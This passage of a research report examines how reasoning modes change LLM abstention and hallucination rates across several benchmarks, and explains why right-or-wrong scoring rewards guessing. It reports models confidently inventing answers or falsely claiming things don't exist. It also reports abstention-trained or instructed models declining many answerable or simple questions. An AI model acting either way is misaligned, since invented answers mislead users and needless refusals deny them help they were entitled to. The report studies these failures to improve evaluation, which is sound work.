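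Many of the abstentions lost with reasoning became claims that the thing asked about doesn't exist. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The correct answer is 4 points, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning on replied that the game has no such item, so the protection would be 0. Thakur and colleagues don't count this as abstention, because the model can't know that nobody has added the item since its training, although the prompt didn't warn the models that the game might have changed. They report that their finding about reasoning changes under a looser rule that counts such answers as abstention. Part of the drop is therefore a switch from "I don't know" to "that doesn't exist", which can still mislead a user.

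### More correct answers and more wrong ones

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows how accuracy and errors can rise together. Answering from memory with reasoning off, it attempted 69.9% of the 700 answerable questions and answered 23.8% of the 700 correctly. It gave about 167 correct answers and 323 wrong ones, and abstained 211 times. On the 300 unanswerable questions, it abstained on 135 and gave an unsupported response to the other 165. The table combines the counts from both sets, with reasoning off and on.

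| Reasoning | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 167 | 488 | 346 |
| On | 270 | 682 | 49 |

Reasoning added about 103 correct answers and 194 wrong ones, but a test that reported only accuracy would show a gain of ten points. These counts are approximate because the accuracy score gives half credit for partly correct answers and a few guesses about the new features may have been right.

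If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, reasoning lowers the total score from −321 to −412. Reasoning raises the score only if the penalty is less than about 0.53 of the reward. On the answerable questions alone, reasoning would slightly improve the score even at the full penalty, so the result depends on how often users ask things the model can't know. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an extreme case. In most of the other models, reasoning changed accuracy from memory by only a few points, so they abstained less often but gained little accuracy.

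### Factual errors in other tests

Other comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning mostly find smaller effects. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested models on medical multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and found that turning on reasoning in Qwen models slightly raised accuracy and slightly lowered abstention. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3's answers to trivia questions with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning corrected some wrong answers but also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

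The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of question. In *HalluWorld* (2026), reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what the supplied material directly shows, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Reasoning barely changed how either model handled uncertainty.

More reasoning sometimes reduces invented answers. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked models about plausible terms that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". When asked what such a term meant, GPT-OSS-20B made up an answer 55% of the time at low reasoning effort and 41% at medium. These figures leave out responses that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, which happened often at medium effort. If those responses were mainly to the hardest questions, the improvement may be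 smaller than it looks.

Jung and Gonen also conclude that reasoning models make up answers more often than standard ones. This is weak evidence about reasoning, since the models differ in other ways and the standard ones vary widely. On the same question about meaning, Qwen3-8B made up an answer 9% of the time and Gemma 3 12B did so 87% of the time.

The newest models can do much better. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested factual knowledge with a prompt that told models it was better to admit ignorance than to be wrong. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% incorrectly, and abstained or was partly right on about 12%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives results for Claude Fable 5.2 on an updated set of questions. The benchmark's net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so accuracy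 minus the net score gives the percentage wrong, to within about a point because of rounding.

| Effort | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Xhigh | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Max | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Fable 5.2 gave slightly more correct answers at higher reasoning effort, with no sign of more wrong ones. Its reasoning can't be turned off, so comparing effort levels doesn't show the overall effect of reasoning. An older Claude model may have behaved differently. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz writes that higher effort often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer.

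Factors other than reasoning mode can produce the same kind of difference between models. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

### Why guessing pays

A likely cause is the way developers score answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. A model whose best guess has probability p of being right can expect

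expected score from guessing = p − λ(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. Guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Under right-or-wrong scoring, λ is 0, so a model should guess whenever it has any chance of being correct. If λ is 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if λ is 3, only when it is more than 75% sure.

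If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing on all of them earns an average of 20 points under right-or-wrong scoring, and abstaining earns none. With λ at 1, each wrong answer loses a point, so guessing would average 20 − 80 = −60 points and abstaining would score higher.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that under right-or-wrong scoring the best strategy is never to abstain, and lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval among the benchmarks that score this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews the evaluations on popular leaderboards and finds that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Benchmark scores influence models indirectly, because developers want to raise them, but reinforcement learning on problems with known solutions trains models directly with the same kind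 of scoring.

Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this explanation in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, lowered abstention. But the reward can't be the only cause, since abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because few examples showed the model how to respond to an incomplete question.

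The incentive could also explain why models express doubt in their traces and then answer anyway, since a model trained under it may have learned to end every trace with an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to indicate when it isn't.

### What it costs to encourage abstention

A prompt can help considerably. A system prompt by Kirichenko and colleagues that described when to abstain increased abstention in both standard and reasoning models, without making them noticeably less selective about when they abstained. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a similar instruction stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from giving false answers in a small test, but each model also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

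In DNR Bench, instructions about unanswerable questions made two models much worse at answering some simple ones. These questions come at the end of prompts that first mention a difficult problem in passing and then ask something simple, such as how things are going. Without the instructions, GPT-4o handled 84% of these prompts correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80%. With the instructions, the rates fell to 8% and 4% because the models stopped answering the simple question.

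Training a model to abstain can make it decline many answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model fine-tuned to abstain when the supplied documents don't support an answer. With wiki passages, it correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it would decline about 268 that are unanswerable and about 395 that have an answer in the wiki. Some of those 395 abstentions would be reasonable, because the search missed the relevant passage for 9% of answerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off abstained on almost as many of the unanswerable questions (87.7%) and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. It is a different and more capable model, so the gap can't be attributed to the training alone.

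A model can abstain more without giving fewer correct answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions for 38.8% of the questions. Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on only about 3%, so Llama gave fewer false descriptions (30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma). But GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on about half of the questions, which would make them frustrating to use.

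A penalty for wrong answers can also reward too much caution. Jackson and colleagues subtracted as many points for a wrong answer as they gave for a correct one. Under this scoring, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36. They suggest halving the penalty in a future version. By the formula above, a model would then score best by answering whenever it was more than one-third sure.
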